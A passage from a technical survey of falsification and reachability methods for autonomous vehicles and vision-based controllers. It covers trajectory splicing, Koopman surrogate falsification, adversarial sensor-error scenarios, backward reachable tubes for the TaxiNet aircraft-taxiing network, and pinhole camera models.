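Bogomolov and colleagues use the reachability tool XSpeed to explore the possible mode sequences, starting with the shortest. If a flowpipe touches the forbidden states, the path to them is an abstract counterexample, a sequence of modes, each with a set of states, that may or may not contain a real run. In the example, the path is "cruise, brake, collision". The car needs 13.5 to 16.7 m to stop and has 16 m, so the flowpipe overlaps the obstacle, but only speeds above about 9.8 m/s cause a crash.

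The next step is to find a real run along this path by trajectory splicing. The method cuts the run at the mode switches and treats each piece as a separate trajectory with its own starting state and dwell time. At first the pieces don't fit together. One might start at 22 m and 9.5 m/s and cruise for half a second, which brings the car to 17.25 m. The braking piece might start at 16 m and 9.9 m/s. The distance between the end of one and the start of the other is

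√(1.25² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.3.

An optimiser adjusts the starting states and dwell times to reduce this distance to zero. In one solution, the car starts at 22 m and 9.9 m/s and cruises for 0.61 seconds. It then starts braking at 16 m and hits the obstacle 2.8 seconds later at about 1.4 m/s. With more modes, the optimiser minimises the sum of all such distances, plus penalties for pieces that miss a guard or end outside the forbidden states.

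The flowpipe limits cruising to between 0.4 and 1 second and the speed at which braking starts to 9 to 10 m/s, which gives the optimiser bounds to search within. Without it, the optimiser would have only the invariants, and "the gap is at least 16 m" puts no upper limit on anything. An earlier version of splicing used only the invariants. It also needed an engineer to supply the mode sequence, usually by watching simulations, whereas XSpeed finds the sequences automatically.

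A total distance below one millionth counts as zero. The result still needs checking, because a piece can begin and end inside its invariant but leave it in between. The method samples points along each piece, and if it finds a violation, it adds a penalty at that point and restarts the optimiser. The check can miss a violation between two sample points, so its reliability depends on how closely the points are spaced.

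Bogomolov and colleagues tested the method on 19 problem instances, with and without the bounds from the flowpipe. It found at least one real counterexample in all 19 instances with the bounds and in 7 without them. Across all instances, XSpeed produced 1,847 abstract counterexamples, and the optimiser turned 48 of them into real ones with the bounds and 12 without.

The speed results are less impressive than they look. The paper reports that the bounds made the search faster in 15 of 19 instances, but this includes the 12 that the search without bounds never solved. These are the times to the first real counterexample, including the reachability analysis, for the other seven:

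| Instance | With bounds | Without bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 55 s | 8 s |
| Navigation 4 | 253 s | 209 s |
| Navigation 5 | 5,480 s | 1,144 s |
| Navigation 6 | 213 s | 1,788 s |
| Navigation 8 | 359 s | 606 s |
| Navigation 9 | 1,729 s | 1,472 s |
| Platooning 1 | 1.58 s | 1.60 s |

The search with bounds was faster in three of the seven instances, in one of them by only two hundredths of a second. In Navigation 5, it went through 45 abstract counterexamples before one worked, compared with 11 for the search without bounds. The slowest instance, Navigation 3, took over ten hours with the bounds because the optimiser tried 231 abstract counterexamples before it found a real one.

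A failed attempt to join the pieces doesn't prove that an abstract counterexample is spurious, since the optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum. For example, the search with bounds converted only one of Navigation 1's two abstract counterexamples into a real one, while the search without bounds converted both.

The models had between 3 and 11 variables, and none included a camera. Most described an object crossing a grid of squares with different dynamics in each square. Only the two platooning instances concerned vehicles, which follow a leader and exchange their positions, speeds and accelerations by radio. When the radio link drops, the automaton switches to a mode with different dynamics. One of these instances took under two seconds and the other 12 minutes.

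### When there are no equations: Koopman models

Splicing needs the differential equations, which a driving simulator often doesn't provide in a usable form. One workaround is to learn a simpler model from simulated runs and compute its reachable sets. The learned model should be linear, because reachability tools handle linear systems far better than nonlinear ones.

Koopman linearisation makes a nonlinear system linear by adding variables. Suppose a car's speed falls by a tenth at each step and its brakes heat up by the square of the speed:

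v(t+1) = 0.9 v(t)
h(t+1) = h(t) + v(t)²

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. Now treat q = v² as a variable in its own right. Since 0.9² = 0.81, the system becomes

v(t+1) = 0.9 v(t)
q(t+1) = 0.81 q(t)
h(t+1) = h(t) + q(t)

and all three equations are linear. The nonlinearity has moved to the start of the run, where q must equal v². If the speed can start anywhere from 9 to 10 m/s, q can start anywhere from 81 to 100, but not every pair is possible: a car at 9 m/s can't have a q of 100. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) presented the first reachability algorithm for linear systems with this kind of restriction on the initial region.

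Few real systems become exactly linear with one extra variable. In practice, software chooses a set of extra variables and fits the matrix to recorded runs, so the linear model is an approximation.

Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, turned this into a search method, implemented in the tool FReaK. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Koopman model to all the simulated runs so far.
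2. Compute the model's reachable set.
3. Find the trajectory in that set with the lowest robustness.
4. Run its starting state and inputs in the real simulator. If the run violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise add it to the data and start again.

The third step is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. These whole-number unknowns represent choices, such as the time step at which a collision happens. Each possible step has a 0-or-1 variable that marks whether the solver has picked it.

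Only the second and third steps are formal, and they concern the learned model. FReaK reports a failure only after the simulator confirms it, so it reports no spurious ones. However, the simulated system may still have a failure when the learned model has none, because nothing bounds the difference between the two.

FReaK needed fewer simulations than any competing tool on 16 of 19 benchmark problems from the 2022 ARCH competition. The problem closest to traffic in that competition has five cars in a row. The falsifier controls the throttle and brake of one car, and a fixed algorithm drives the other four. The averages below cover only successful attempts and come from Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, where each tool had ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

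| Requirement | Random sampling | ARIsTEO | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last gap never exceeds 40 | 10 | 28 | 4 |
| Last gap reaches 15 at some point in every 30 s | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Within 20 s, first gap stays small or last gap grows large | 78 | 73 | 6 |
| Last gap regularly stays above 8 for 5 s | No failure found | No failure found | 177 |
| A wide first gap soon leads to a wide last gap | 29 | 31 | 48 |
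| Every gap stays above 7.5 for 50 s | 338 (7 of 10 attempts) | 320 (7 of 10 attempts) | 111 |

FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts on all six requirements, although random sampling beat it on one. ARIsTEO also learns a surrogate, checks each failure on the original system and refits the surrogate if the failure was spurious, but it searches the surrogate with S-TaLiRo instead of computing a reachable set. The two tools also learn different kinds of surrogate, so the table doesn't show whether the reachable set explains the difference between the last two columns.

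The whole-number variables are the bottleneck, since the solving time can grow exponentially with their number. Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, expressed robustness without them. They also weighted the fit of the Koopman model to compensate for its errors. On the competition benchmarks, the weighting reduced the computation and the number of simulations. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) replaces the linear model with learned nonlinear equations. It searches them using gradients, which show directly how to change the input to lower the robustness. FReaK didn't enter the latest competition, according to Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*.

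FReaK would have more difficulty with a car that steers by camera. In the 2025 competition, it used at most 20 extra variables, each a smooth, wave-like function of the state. These functions can model a car that brakes slightly later as its speed rises, but they are poorly suited to modeling a network that detects a van from one position and misses it from the next.

### Tests and proofs on the same traffic scene

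Simulated runs can also show where a reachability analysis is worth the effort. *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) presents AVCAD, a toolchain that translates each traffic scene into a hybrid automaton and passes it to both S-TaLiRo and dReach, a reachability tool. S-TaLiRo can handle larger scenes, while dReach covers the whole initial region. dReach returns either "safe", which is a proof, or "δ-unsafe", which means that the system would reach a slightly enlarged unsafe set if disturbed by a small amount δ. A δ-unsafe system may still be safe, but the researchers argue that one so close to failure needs a better design anyway.

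AVCAD comes with five scenarios drawn from US accident statistics, and the paper works through three of them.

At a T-junction, the car under test stops, waits for a gap and turns right. The first crash found was due to a modelling mistake that let the other car accelerate at any moment and hit the test car from behind. The researchers excluded such cases, and S-TaLiRo then found a real fault, in which the test car pulled out in front of an accelerating vehicle. dReach returned "δ-unsafe" for the same fault in 84 seconds. After the researchers tightened the guard for pulling out to account for the other car's speed, dReach proved the scene safe in 42 seconds. The proof took nine minutes when the other car's starting position was uncertain and its motion had extra noise.

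The motorway slip road example shows why the order of the tools matters. The car used a cruise controller designed for straight roads, and on the curved ramp it kept switching between holding its speed and holding its distance. S-TaLiRo exposed the problem within 8 seconds, while dReach needed more than five hours to return "δ-unsafe". The researchers then plotted the robustness of 1,000 simulated runs and saw that the car did well on longer ramps. When they gave dReach only that part of the initial region, it proved the part safe in about three minutes.

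On the multi-lane motorway, S-TaLiRo also searched over the curvature of the road. It found a rear-end collision in a bend with a radius of 100 m, where the car misjudged its distance because it measured in a straight line. After the researchers adjusted the controller, the car kept at least 5.5 m from other vehicles in all 10,000 further runs. The evidence for safety in this scene comes only from simulation, not from a proof.

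The proofs cover simplified vehicles. A real trajectory planner solves an optimisation problem that dReach can't handle, so AVCAD replaces it with a neural network trained on the planner's solutions. The proofs also assume that the car knows its own state and its distance from other traffic to within a fixed error, and they don't model the camera that produces those estimates. A game engine produces realistic pictures of the crashes only afterwards, for the engineers to look at.

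### Making traffic difficult on purpose

Reachable sets can also measure how difficult a scene is before any driving software runs in it. Moritz Klischat's doctoral thesis uses the drivable area, the part of the road a vehicle can still reach without a collision. An optimiser changes the movements of the other road users to shrink this area.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After two seconds it can be anywhere from 14 to 26 m further on, a stretch of 12 m. If another car occupies the lane from 15 m onwards by then, only 1 m of that stretch is free. The test car can still avoid a crash, but it has to brake almost as hard as it can from the start. Moving the other car another metre closer would leave no free space, and no software could pass the test, so an engineer looking for faults would stop short of that point.

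The drivable area comes from a model of the vehicle's motion, not from its software, so the same scenes can test any planner. A particular planner may still avoid a crash when the area is small, so only simulating it in the scene shows whether it fails.

A test suite needs varied scenes as well as difficult ones. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, adapts a framework from space applications to generate traffic scenes from a small symbolic model. The model represents a three-lane motorway with the test car in the middle lane and two other cars that can change lanes, brake and accelerate. Time advances in one-second steps. A car at the top speed of 12 m/s covers 12 m per step and could jump over another car, so the model requires cars in the same lane to keep their order.

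The engineer lists the situations of interest as combinations of conditions, for example "a car starts behind on the left and ends up directly ahead". For each one, VIVAS gives a model checker the claim that the combination can never occur. A model checker is a program that searches a model for violations of a claim, and any violation it finds here is a sequence of moves that produces that situation.

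VIVAS then fills in the missing details, such as the exact time of day, and runs the scene in CARLA. The researchers chose four publicly available driving agents that use machine learning to interpret camera images, and three of these also use lidar. A monitor checks whether the agent met the requirement and whether the planned situation occurred. The second check is necessary because the agent may drive differently from the model. If it brakes early, the other car may never be directly ahead, and the run doesn't count towards coverage even if nothing goes wrong.

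VIVAS completes its formal analysis before the simulated drive begins. The analysis establishes that a situation is possible in the symbolic model, where the test car has perfect perception. Only the simulation determines whether the agent fails. The model of the test car therefore doesn't need to over-approximate the real software, which would be extremely hard to do for a neural network. An inaccurate model wastes tests but can't produce a false proof of safety.

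### Attacking a controller through its sensors

A car's motion is often easy to describe even if its controller is not. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) uses this difference to treat driving as a game. The controller tries to keep the car safe, while an opponent chooses the disturbances (such as a gust of wind) and the sensor errors within fixed limits. The analysis uses equations for the motion and the sensor errors. It can query the controller for its command at any given sensor reading, but doesn't use the controller's internal workings.

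The calculation starts at the obstacle and works backwards. It begins with the hopeless states, from which the opponent can force a crash whatever the controller does. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Find a sensor reading that is dangerous for every possible command. For each command, there must be some true state, compatible with the reading, from which the opponent can push the car into the set computed so far.
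2. Ask the controller what it does at this reading.
3. Compute all the true states, compatible with the reading, from which that command lets the opponent push the car into the set. These states form the set for the next round.

If the sets reach back to the initial region, the method runs the moves forward from there to produce a complete sequence ending in a crash. Each set is an inner approximation, so it may miss dangerous states but contains no harmless ones. A crash found this way can therefore happen in the model, though the method can overlook others.

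Yang and Ozay tried this on a neural network that steers past a parked truck in CARLA, using small images of 3,072 numbers each. The car can't slow down, and at each step it moves 1.5 m forward and at most about 0.18 m sideways. The truck blocks 1.5 m on either side of the centre line. The sensor error is at most 0.17 m sideways.

Suppose the network always steers as hard as it can towards the side the car appears to be on. The car is 0.10 m right of centre, but the error makes it appear 0.07 m to the left, so it steers left and ends up 0.08 m left of centre. The error then makes it appear 0.09 m to the right, and it steers back to where it was. The car can keep swerving back and forth like this all the way to the truck. From the centre line, it needs nine steps of steady steering to clear the truck, so once it is within about 13 m, it will crash even if it sees its position perfectly from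 then on.

The real network changes its steering less abruptly but has a similar weak spot in the middle of the road, where the method found a crash in 41 seconds. With random disturbances and errors, the car typically passed the truck safely.

In another example, two cars approach a junction without signs or lights. Each runs the same planning software and estimates its own position more accurately than the other's. The software gives priority to the car that can cross sooner. The method found a case where the cars have identical positions and speeds, but estimation errors make each car's software give its own car priority, so both accelerate and collide. Dozens of random simulations had shown no collision. The search took about 29 minutes. S-TaLiRo found no collision in nearly 13 hours, but the planner was so slow that this allowed only 50 runs. Yang and Ozay themselves call such comparisons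 unfair, because S-TaLiRo works without the equations of motion.

They also generated 18 random obstacle courses with 2 to 10 state variables. The method found a crash in every course, starting inside the initial region in 11 of them and outside it in the other seven. They ran ten simulations from each of the 18 starting points, with random disturbances and errors, and only 6 of the 180 ended in a violation.

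Those 6 in 180 can count for or against the method, because it finds failures that random testing would probably miss, but does so by choosing every error to do the most damage. In the truck example, the error has to change sides at every step, in time with the steering, which independent random errors would rarely do for long. The same glare or shadow can affect many images in a row, so a camera's errors aren't independent, but they would tend to keep pushing the estimate to the same side.

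The method also requires a controller without memory, which bases each command only on the latest reading. A controller that stored its earlier choice of the left side could keep to it, and the attack in the truck example would then fail.

For cameras, Yang and Ozay give the network a correct image taken from a slightly wrong position. Varying the position instead of the pixels reduces the search from 3,072 numbers to two. They show that ordinary image noise could produce the same picture, but this requires the further assumption that a small movement of the car changes the image by only a limited amount. They concede that real cameras rarely meet this condition. At the edge of an object, a tiny movement can switch a pixel from the red of the truck to the grey of the road.

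## Can reachability find the camera images that lead to a crash?

Yang and Ozay's attack works backwards from the obstacle, but it must assume that a small movement of the car changes the image only slightly. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) also work backwards, and they take the images from a simulator. They render one image for each point on a grid of states and compute which of those states end in a crash. The images from those states show what the camera records before a crash.

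### The backward reachable tube

A backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which the closed loop enters the unsafe set within a fixed time horizon. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from a backward reachable set, which they define as only the states that lead to the unsafe set at the end of the horizon. An aircraft that rolls off the runway and back on before the horizon ends starts in the tube but not in the set. The tube is computed backward from the unsafe set, unlike a flowpipe, which is computed forward from an initial region.

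Computing the tube requires two functions. The first, l(s), is the distance from state s to the unsafe set, and it is zero or negative inside that set. The second, the value function V(s, t), is the smallest value of l on the trajectory that starts from s at time t and runs to the horizon T. V(s, t) is the robustness of the requirement "never enter the unsafe set" over that period, so the tube consists of all states where V(s, 0) is zero or less.

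V satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(s, C(P(s))), l(s) − V } = 0, with V(s, T) = l(s)

- C(P(s)) is, as before, the controller's action on the camera image from state s.
- f is now the rate at which each state variable changes under that action.
- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state.
- ∇V lists the slopes of V in the direction of each state variable. Its product with f is known as the Hamiltonian.

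The sum ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves. Before the closest approach, this rate is zero because the smallest distance ahead stays the same. At the closest approach, V equals the current distance, so l(s) − V is zero instead. Neither expression can be negative, so the smaller of them is always zero.

For the braking car from the first section, with a gap d, a speed v and a horizon long enough for the car to stop, V is the robustness found there, d − v²/6. Its slope is 1 with respect to the gap and −v/3 with respect to the speed. The gap changes at a rate of −v and the speed at −3, so the Hamiltonian is −v + v = 0. Since l − V is v²/6, which is never negative, the equation holds.

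The general equation also covers a controller that chooses among actions and a disturbance, such as wind, that opposes the controller's actions. Chakraborty and Bansal analyse a fixed controller without disturbances, so their version requires no optimisation.

### One image for each grid point

C(P(s)) has no formula, but a numerical solver needs the action only at the points of its grid, and a simulator can supply those:

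1. Lay a uniform grid over the states.
2. At each grid point, render the camera's image, feed it to the controller and store the action.
3. Set V equal to l at the end of the horizon, then step backwards in time, updating V at every grid point from the stored action and the values at neighbouring points.
4. Collect the states where V is zero or less, and examine the images from those states and from the trajectories that start there.

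A simulated run has to render a new image at every control step, even in places that an earlier run has already passed through. The grid method renders each image only once, however many trajectories pass nearby. It also searches over states instead of images, which in the first case study means searching over three numbers rather than 216,000.

### An aircraft that follows the wrong line

The first vehicle was a Cessna 208B taxiing at a constant 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane. Its state consists of its sideways distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the sideways distance and heading from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a short formula converts these estimates into a turn rate. The unsafe set contains all states in which the aircraft is 10 m or more from the centreline, which means it has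 left the runway.

The grid had 101 values for each variable and covered 150 m of one runway at Grant County International Airport. Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for an ideal network that estimates the state perfectly. That tube lies inside the real network's tube, and the states that are only in the real network's tube lead to failures that better perception would prevent.

Many of these states were near the edges of the runway, with the aircraft pointing away from the centreline. The camera then captures only a small part of the runway, and TaxiNet's estimates are far off. The tube was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, although the ideal tube was symmetrical. This is because the camera is on the right wing, which has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left side.

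The oddest failure appeared as a bulge in the tube 110 m along the runway. TaxiNet misidentified a painted strip at the side as the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. When the researchers covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely from the same start.

At night the bulge shrank because the strip was too dark to mislead the network. To check this explanation, the researchers pasted the daytime strip into the night image at various strengths, and the estimate became more accurate as the strip got fainter. But darkness caused failures elsewhere. At 190 m, starting positions near the left edge were safe in the morning but unsafe at night, when the centreline was hard to see.

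### A robot that drives into walls

The second vehicle was a wheeled robot simulated in scans of real office buildings. Its state has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning speed. A neural network receives a colour image, the two speeds and the goal, and outputs a waypoint. A conventional planner then computes a smooth path to that waypoint. The robot has access to its exact state but has no map of the obstacles.

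The researchers computed a reach-avoid tube, which contains the states from which the robot gets within 0.3 m of its goal without hitting anything. They treated all other states as unsafe, including any from which the robot avoids a collision but runs out of time.

The failures were of three kinds:

- **Clipped obstacles.** Close to furniture, the robot turned too little and hit a table corner or the legs of a chair. Starting further back gave the camera a clearer view, and the robot reached its goal.
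- **Narrow gaps.** The network placed waypoints in gaps too narrow for the robot, for example between a chair and a table. It was also unreliable in passages that were just wide enough.
- **Surfaces treated as open space.** The network placed a waypoint inside a wall, but not after the researchers had given the wall the colour of another one. The robot also drove into a glass door with floor visible behind it.

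### How much time the tube saves

| | Aircraft | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 | 5 |
| Grid | 101 × 101 × 101 | 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 |
| Images to render | 1.03 million | 24 million |
| Time for the whole method | 6.5 hours | 6.5 days |
| Time per simulated run | 6 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Estimated time to simulate a run from every grid point | 67.5 days | About 11,000 days |

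The last row makes the method look better than it is, since nobody looking for a failure would simulate a run from every grid point. Chakraborty and Bansal report that random search needed 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the painted strip, or about 15 minutes at six seconds a run. In the 6.5 hours it took to compute the tube, random search would find about 27 such failures.

Random search doesn't provide the map. An engineer with 27 scattered crashes still has to work out that they share a cause, whereas the tube shows a bulge at one place on the runway and a different shape at night. Finding the cause was still manual work. The paper doesn't compare the method with guided searches such as those of S-TaLiRo or VerifAI, so it doesn't show whether the method finds rare failures faster.

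### Overriding the controller

A tube can also be used to label images automatically, because the simulator can render an image from any state and the tube shows whether that state leads to a failure. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) computed 12 tubes for TaxiNet, covering three runways in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They used the tubes to label 240,000 images, then trained a second network to recognise the images that lead to failure. This network checks every image while the aircraft taxis and can trigger a fallback.

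Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with DeepReach, which trains a neural network to represent V by penalising it wherever it violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. One network covered a runway at three times of day and in two cloud conditions. It took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid, and most of that time still went into rendering images and running TaxiNet. Training a single network for all five runways was unstable.

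The researchers found that the size of TaxiNet's error is a poor predictor of whether the aircraft will leave the runway. From some states the aircraft recovered after a large error, and from others it left the runway after a small one. A simpler detector that flagged only images with large errors would therefore miss some that lead to failure.

They set the detector's threshold to catch 99.5% of failure images similar to those in a calibration set, then tested it on evening images, a time of day absent from training. On average, it caught 99.2% of the failure images and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. At San Francisco, one of two airports new to the detector, it caught 99.9% of failure images but classified only 70 to 72% of all images correctly, so almost all its mistakes were false alarms. At Newark, the other new airport, it caught 98.1% in clear weather. The 99.5% target is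 statistically guaranteed only for images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, and images from a new airport are not.

The fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image. This shrank the tube from 25.75% to 14.83% of the state space, a reduction of 42%. Gupta and colleagues had reached 18.24% with the earlier detector. Some of the reduction may come from delaying failures rather than preventing them. At 25 images per second, the fallback takes 20 seconds to stop an aircraft moving at 5 m/s, but the tube covers only 10 seconds. If the fallback makes an aircraft leave the runway after 12 seconds instead of 9, the tube no longer includes that failure, even though the aircraft still leaves the runway.

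False alarms are more dangerous on the road than on an empty runway, where they waste little besides time, because a car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. Two other projects tested overrides on road traffic, though neither used backward tubes. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network on driving data from Las Vegas to predict whether a planned path is still safe after the car has failed to detect another road user. The network was right about 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a method that rejects any path crossing the undetected road user's forward reachable tube. The network depends on a separate monitor for the undetected road user's approximate position.

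*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes tests of a correction module in 54 CARLA scenarios. The module learns from data which true states could have produced each perception output. Without the module, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only 9 with learned perception. The module made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. In the other 12, the true state fell outside the learned set, which violated an assumption required for the method's safety guarantee.

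### Retraining the controller

Engineers can also use the failure images to improve TaxiNet itself. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal took images from inside the tubes for one runway, in the morning and at night, and labelled them with the aircraft's true position and heading. They then continued training the network on the original data plus these images. The tube shrank by 20%. On a second runway, which none of the new images showed, the estimation error fell by 10%, but some starting states that had been safe became unsafe. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

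The experiment has no control group given the same number of ordinary images, so it doesn't show that the failure images made the difference. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, gives some reason for doubt. It used VerifAI to test a version of TaxiNet from Boeing in about 4,000 random runs. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

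Retraining from scratch on a more varied set of the same size raised the success rate to 82%. The researchers then tried adding 20% more images to that set. Success rose to 85% with ordinary images, stayed at 82% with images from a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned, and fell to 73% with images of a troublesome runway intersection. A new training set with extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway raised success to 86%, though the aircraft did worse on the rest of the runway. Knowing where the failures lie is useful, but simply adding them to the training data may not be the best way to use that information.

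### Why the tube is not a proof

States outside the tube may still be unsafe, because the solver only has the network's actions at grid points. Grid points on the runway are 1.5 m apart lengthwise. TaxiNet processes 33 images per second, so at 5 m/s the aircraft takes about ten images between one row of grid points and the next. The solver has none of these images and in effect interpolates the actions. A single error over such a short distance would rarely matter, but the method does not limit how much the network's output can vary between grid points. The robot's grid is coarser. If its 21 headings cover a full circle, they are about 17 degrees apart, and turning a camera by that much can bring a different obstacle into view.

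The computed tube can therefore leave out real failures, so it is not an over-approximation, and it can also include harmless starting states. Chakraborty and Bansal call it an approximation. They simulated selected trajectories from inside it but don't report what share of its states lead to a failure. Any simulated run that leaves the runway is still a counterexample for that simulator, however rough the tube is, so the method is a good guide for falsification.

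A finer grid would reduce the error, but Solanki and colleagues note that it is hard to predict how fine is fine enough. They instead train a network to represent V and use an automated solver to prove that it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation everywhere to within a small error. If that error is at most ε₂, and the network is off by at most ε₁ at the end of the horizon, then V at time t is off by at most

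ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Enlarging the learned tube by this amount gives a true over-approximation. The paper demonstrates this on a system with two variables, position and speed. The solver needs the motion as a formula, which a rendered image doesn't provide.

A second obstacle is that each added state variable multiplies the running time. A fourth variable with 101 values would increase the running time for the aircraft from 6.5 hours to about 27 days, and a fifth would increase it to more than seven years. Modeling a car that follows another car takes at least five variables: the car's position in the lane, its heading, its speed, the gap between the cars and the other car's speed.

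Learned tubes avoid the grid but introduce their own errors. DeepReach's training penalises estimates of V that are too high and too low equally, although only the high ones make unsafe states look safe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) changed the training to push estimates of V lower. In a six-variable model of two aircraft on a collision course, this cut the rate of unsafe states classified as safe from 1.23% to 0.06%. They also tested a drone with 13 variables, where no exact solution exists for comparison. None of their systems has a camera. Their guarantee applies to the exact solution that the network approximates. For the trained network, they have only statistical bounds from sampled points, which they say are not a formal certificate.

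Even an exact tube would hold for only one rendered environment. On the Grant County runway, the same starting state could be safe at night and unsafe in the morning. Fremont and colleagues varied the time of day continuously and found that Boeing's version performed erratically on clear afternoons. The aircraft's shadow was moving across the image, and the problem disappeared when they turned off shadows in X-Plane. Tubes computed for one morning hour and one night hour could not have revealed this afternoon failure.

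*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) gets closer to a proof by leaving the images out of the analysis. It assumes that TaxiNet's estimates are never off by more than a fixed amount, and computes the tube for the worst possible errors within that limit. The result covers every runway and lighting condition for which the limit holds. The limits were based on TaxiNet's errors on a test set of X-Plane images. For limits that covered up to 99.68% of those errors, no errors within the limits could take an aircraft that started on the centreline off the runway within 20 seconds.

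The remaining 0.32% is about one image in 300. If errors beyond the limit occur as often as in the test set, a 20-second run at 33 images per second would contain about two such images. They would probably do little harm, since the proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every other moment. But the proof doesn't cover them, and there could be many more on a runway unlike those in the test set.

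## How are cameras and lidars described so that a proof can use them?

Lin, Pinto and Bansal kept camera images out of their proof by assuming a limit on TaxiNet's errors. Without such an assumption, an analysis has to account for every image the camera could record from a range of positions. Researchers make this possible by replacing the real camera or lidar with an idealised one that a few formulas describe completely.

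### From triangles to pixels

Habeeb and colleagues use the pinhole camera, a standard model in computer graphics. Light enters a box through a tiny hole and forms an upside-down image on film at the back. To get an upright image, programmers place an imaginary canvas in front of the hole, at the same distance as the film. Five numbers describe this camera: the focal length (the distance from the hole to the film), the width and height of the canvas, and the number of pixels across and down. The camera on their drone has a focal length of 35 mm and a canvas 25.07 mm wide and 18.67 mm high, with 49 pixels each way. At a distance of 10 m, its view is about 7.2 m wide.

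The computer turns a scene of coloured triangles into an image in five steps:

1. Subtract the camera's position from the position of every vertex (corner of a triangle). Now x and y measure how far the vertex lies to the right of the camera and above it, and z measures how far ahead it lies.
2. Discard all triangles outside the field of view, which is a pyramid with its tip at the camera.
3. Clip the triangles that are partly in view, by cutting off what sticks out and dividing the rest into new triangles.
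4. Project each vertex onto the canvas at the point (l·x/z, l·y/z), where l is the focal length.
5. Find the pixel that contains each projected vertex, and draw a new triangle between the top-left corners of those three pixels. Colour every pixel whose centre lies inside it, blending the colours of the vertices. If several triangles cover a pixel, keep the colour of the nearest.

The projection rule comes from similar triangles. If the top of a post is 1 m to the right of the camera and 10 m ahead, it appears 35 × 1/10 = 3.5 mm to the right of the centre of the canvas. If the post were 20 m ahead, it would appear only 1.75 mm from the centre.

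The pixels of this camera are 25.07/49 ≈ 0.512 mm wide. Counting from zero at the centre, the top of the post falls in column 6, because 3.5/0.512 ≈ 6.84 and the computer rounds down. Step 5 uses only the pixel each vertex falls in, not the vertex's exact position within it. The image is therefore a discrete function of the camera's position: it stays the same as long as every vertex stays in its pixel, and changes abruptly when one crosses into the next. Yang and Ozay had to assume that such jumps do not occur.

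The argument still holds for triangles fully in view when we account for distance. A sideways move leaves every z unchanged, and a forward move reduces every z by the same amount, so the nearest triangle at each pixel remains the nearest.

### Positions that share an image

An image-invariant region is a set of camera positions from which the rendered image is identical in every pixel. For a single vertex, the region follows from the rounding rule. Let w be the width of a pixel, D the distance ahead to the vertex, x₀ the sideways position of the vertex and x that of the camera. The vertex stays in column a as long as

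a ≤ l(x₀ − x) / (wD) < a + 1.

Solving for the camera's position gives

x₀ − (a + 1)wD/l < x ≤ x₀ − awD/l,

which is a band of width wD/l. For a vertex 10 m away, this is 0.512 mm × 10 m / 35 mm, or about 14.6 cm. The top of the post lies near one side of its pixel, so the camera can move 12.3 cm to the right but only 2.3 cm to the left before the image changes. With 1,920 pixels across the same canvas, the whole band is about 3.7 mm wide.

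With the pixel's height, the same inequalities limit vertical movement to a band of 10.9 cm for the 49-pixel camera. Both bands narrow as the camera approaches the vertex. The sideways band is 1.5 cm wide at 1 m, so the regions are smallest where the vehicle is closest to a collision.

In three dimensions, the region for one vertex is a pyramid with its tip at the vertex. Multiplying the first inequality by wD makes it linear in the camera's coordinates, so the pyramid has flat sides, and software for polyhedra can handle it exactly.

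A triangle has three vertices, each with a column and a row, which makes six pairs of inequalities. The camera must satisfy all of them at once. The table shows the sideways part for three vertices that are all 10 m ahead of the 49-pixel camera:

| Vertex lies to the right by | Pixel column | Camera can move left | Camera can move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 6 | 2.3 cm | 12.3 cm |
| 1.2 m | 8 | 11.6 cm | 3.0 cm |
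| 1.5 m | 10 | 10.8 cm | 3.8 cm |
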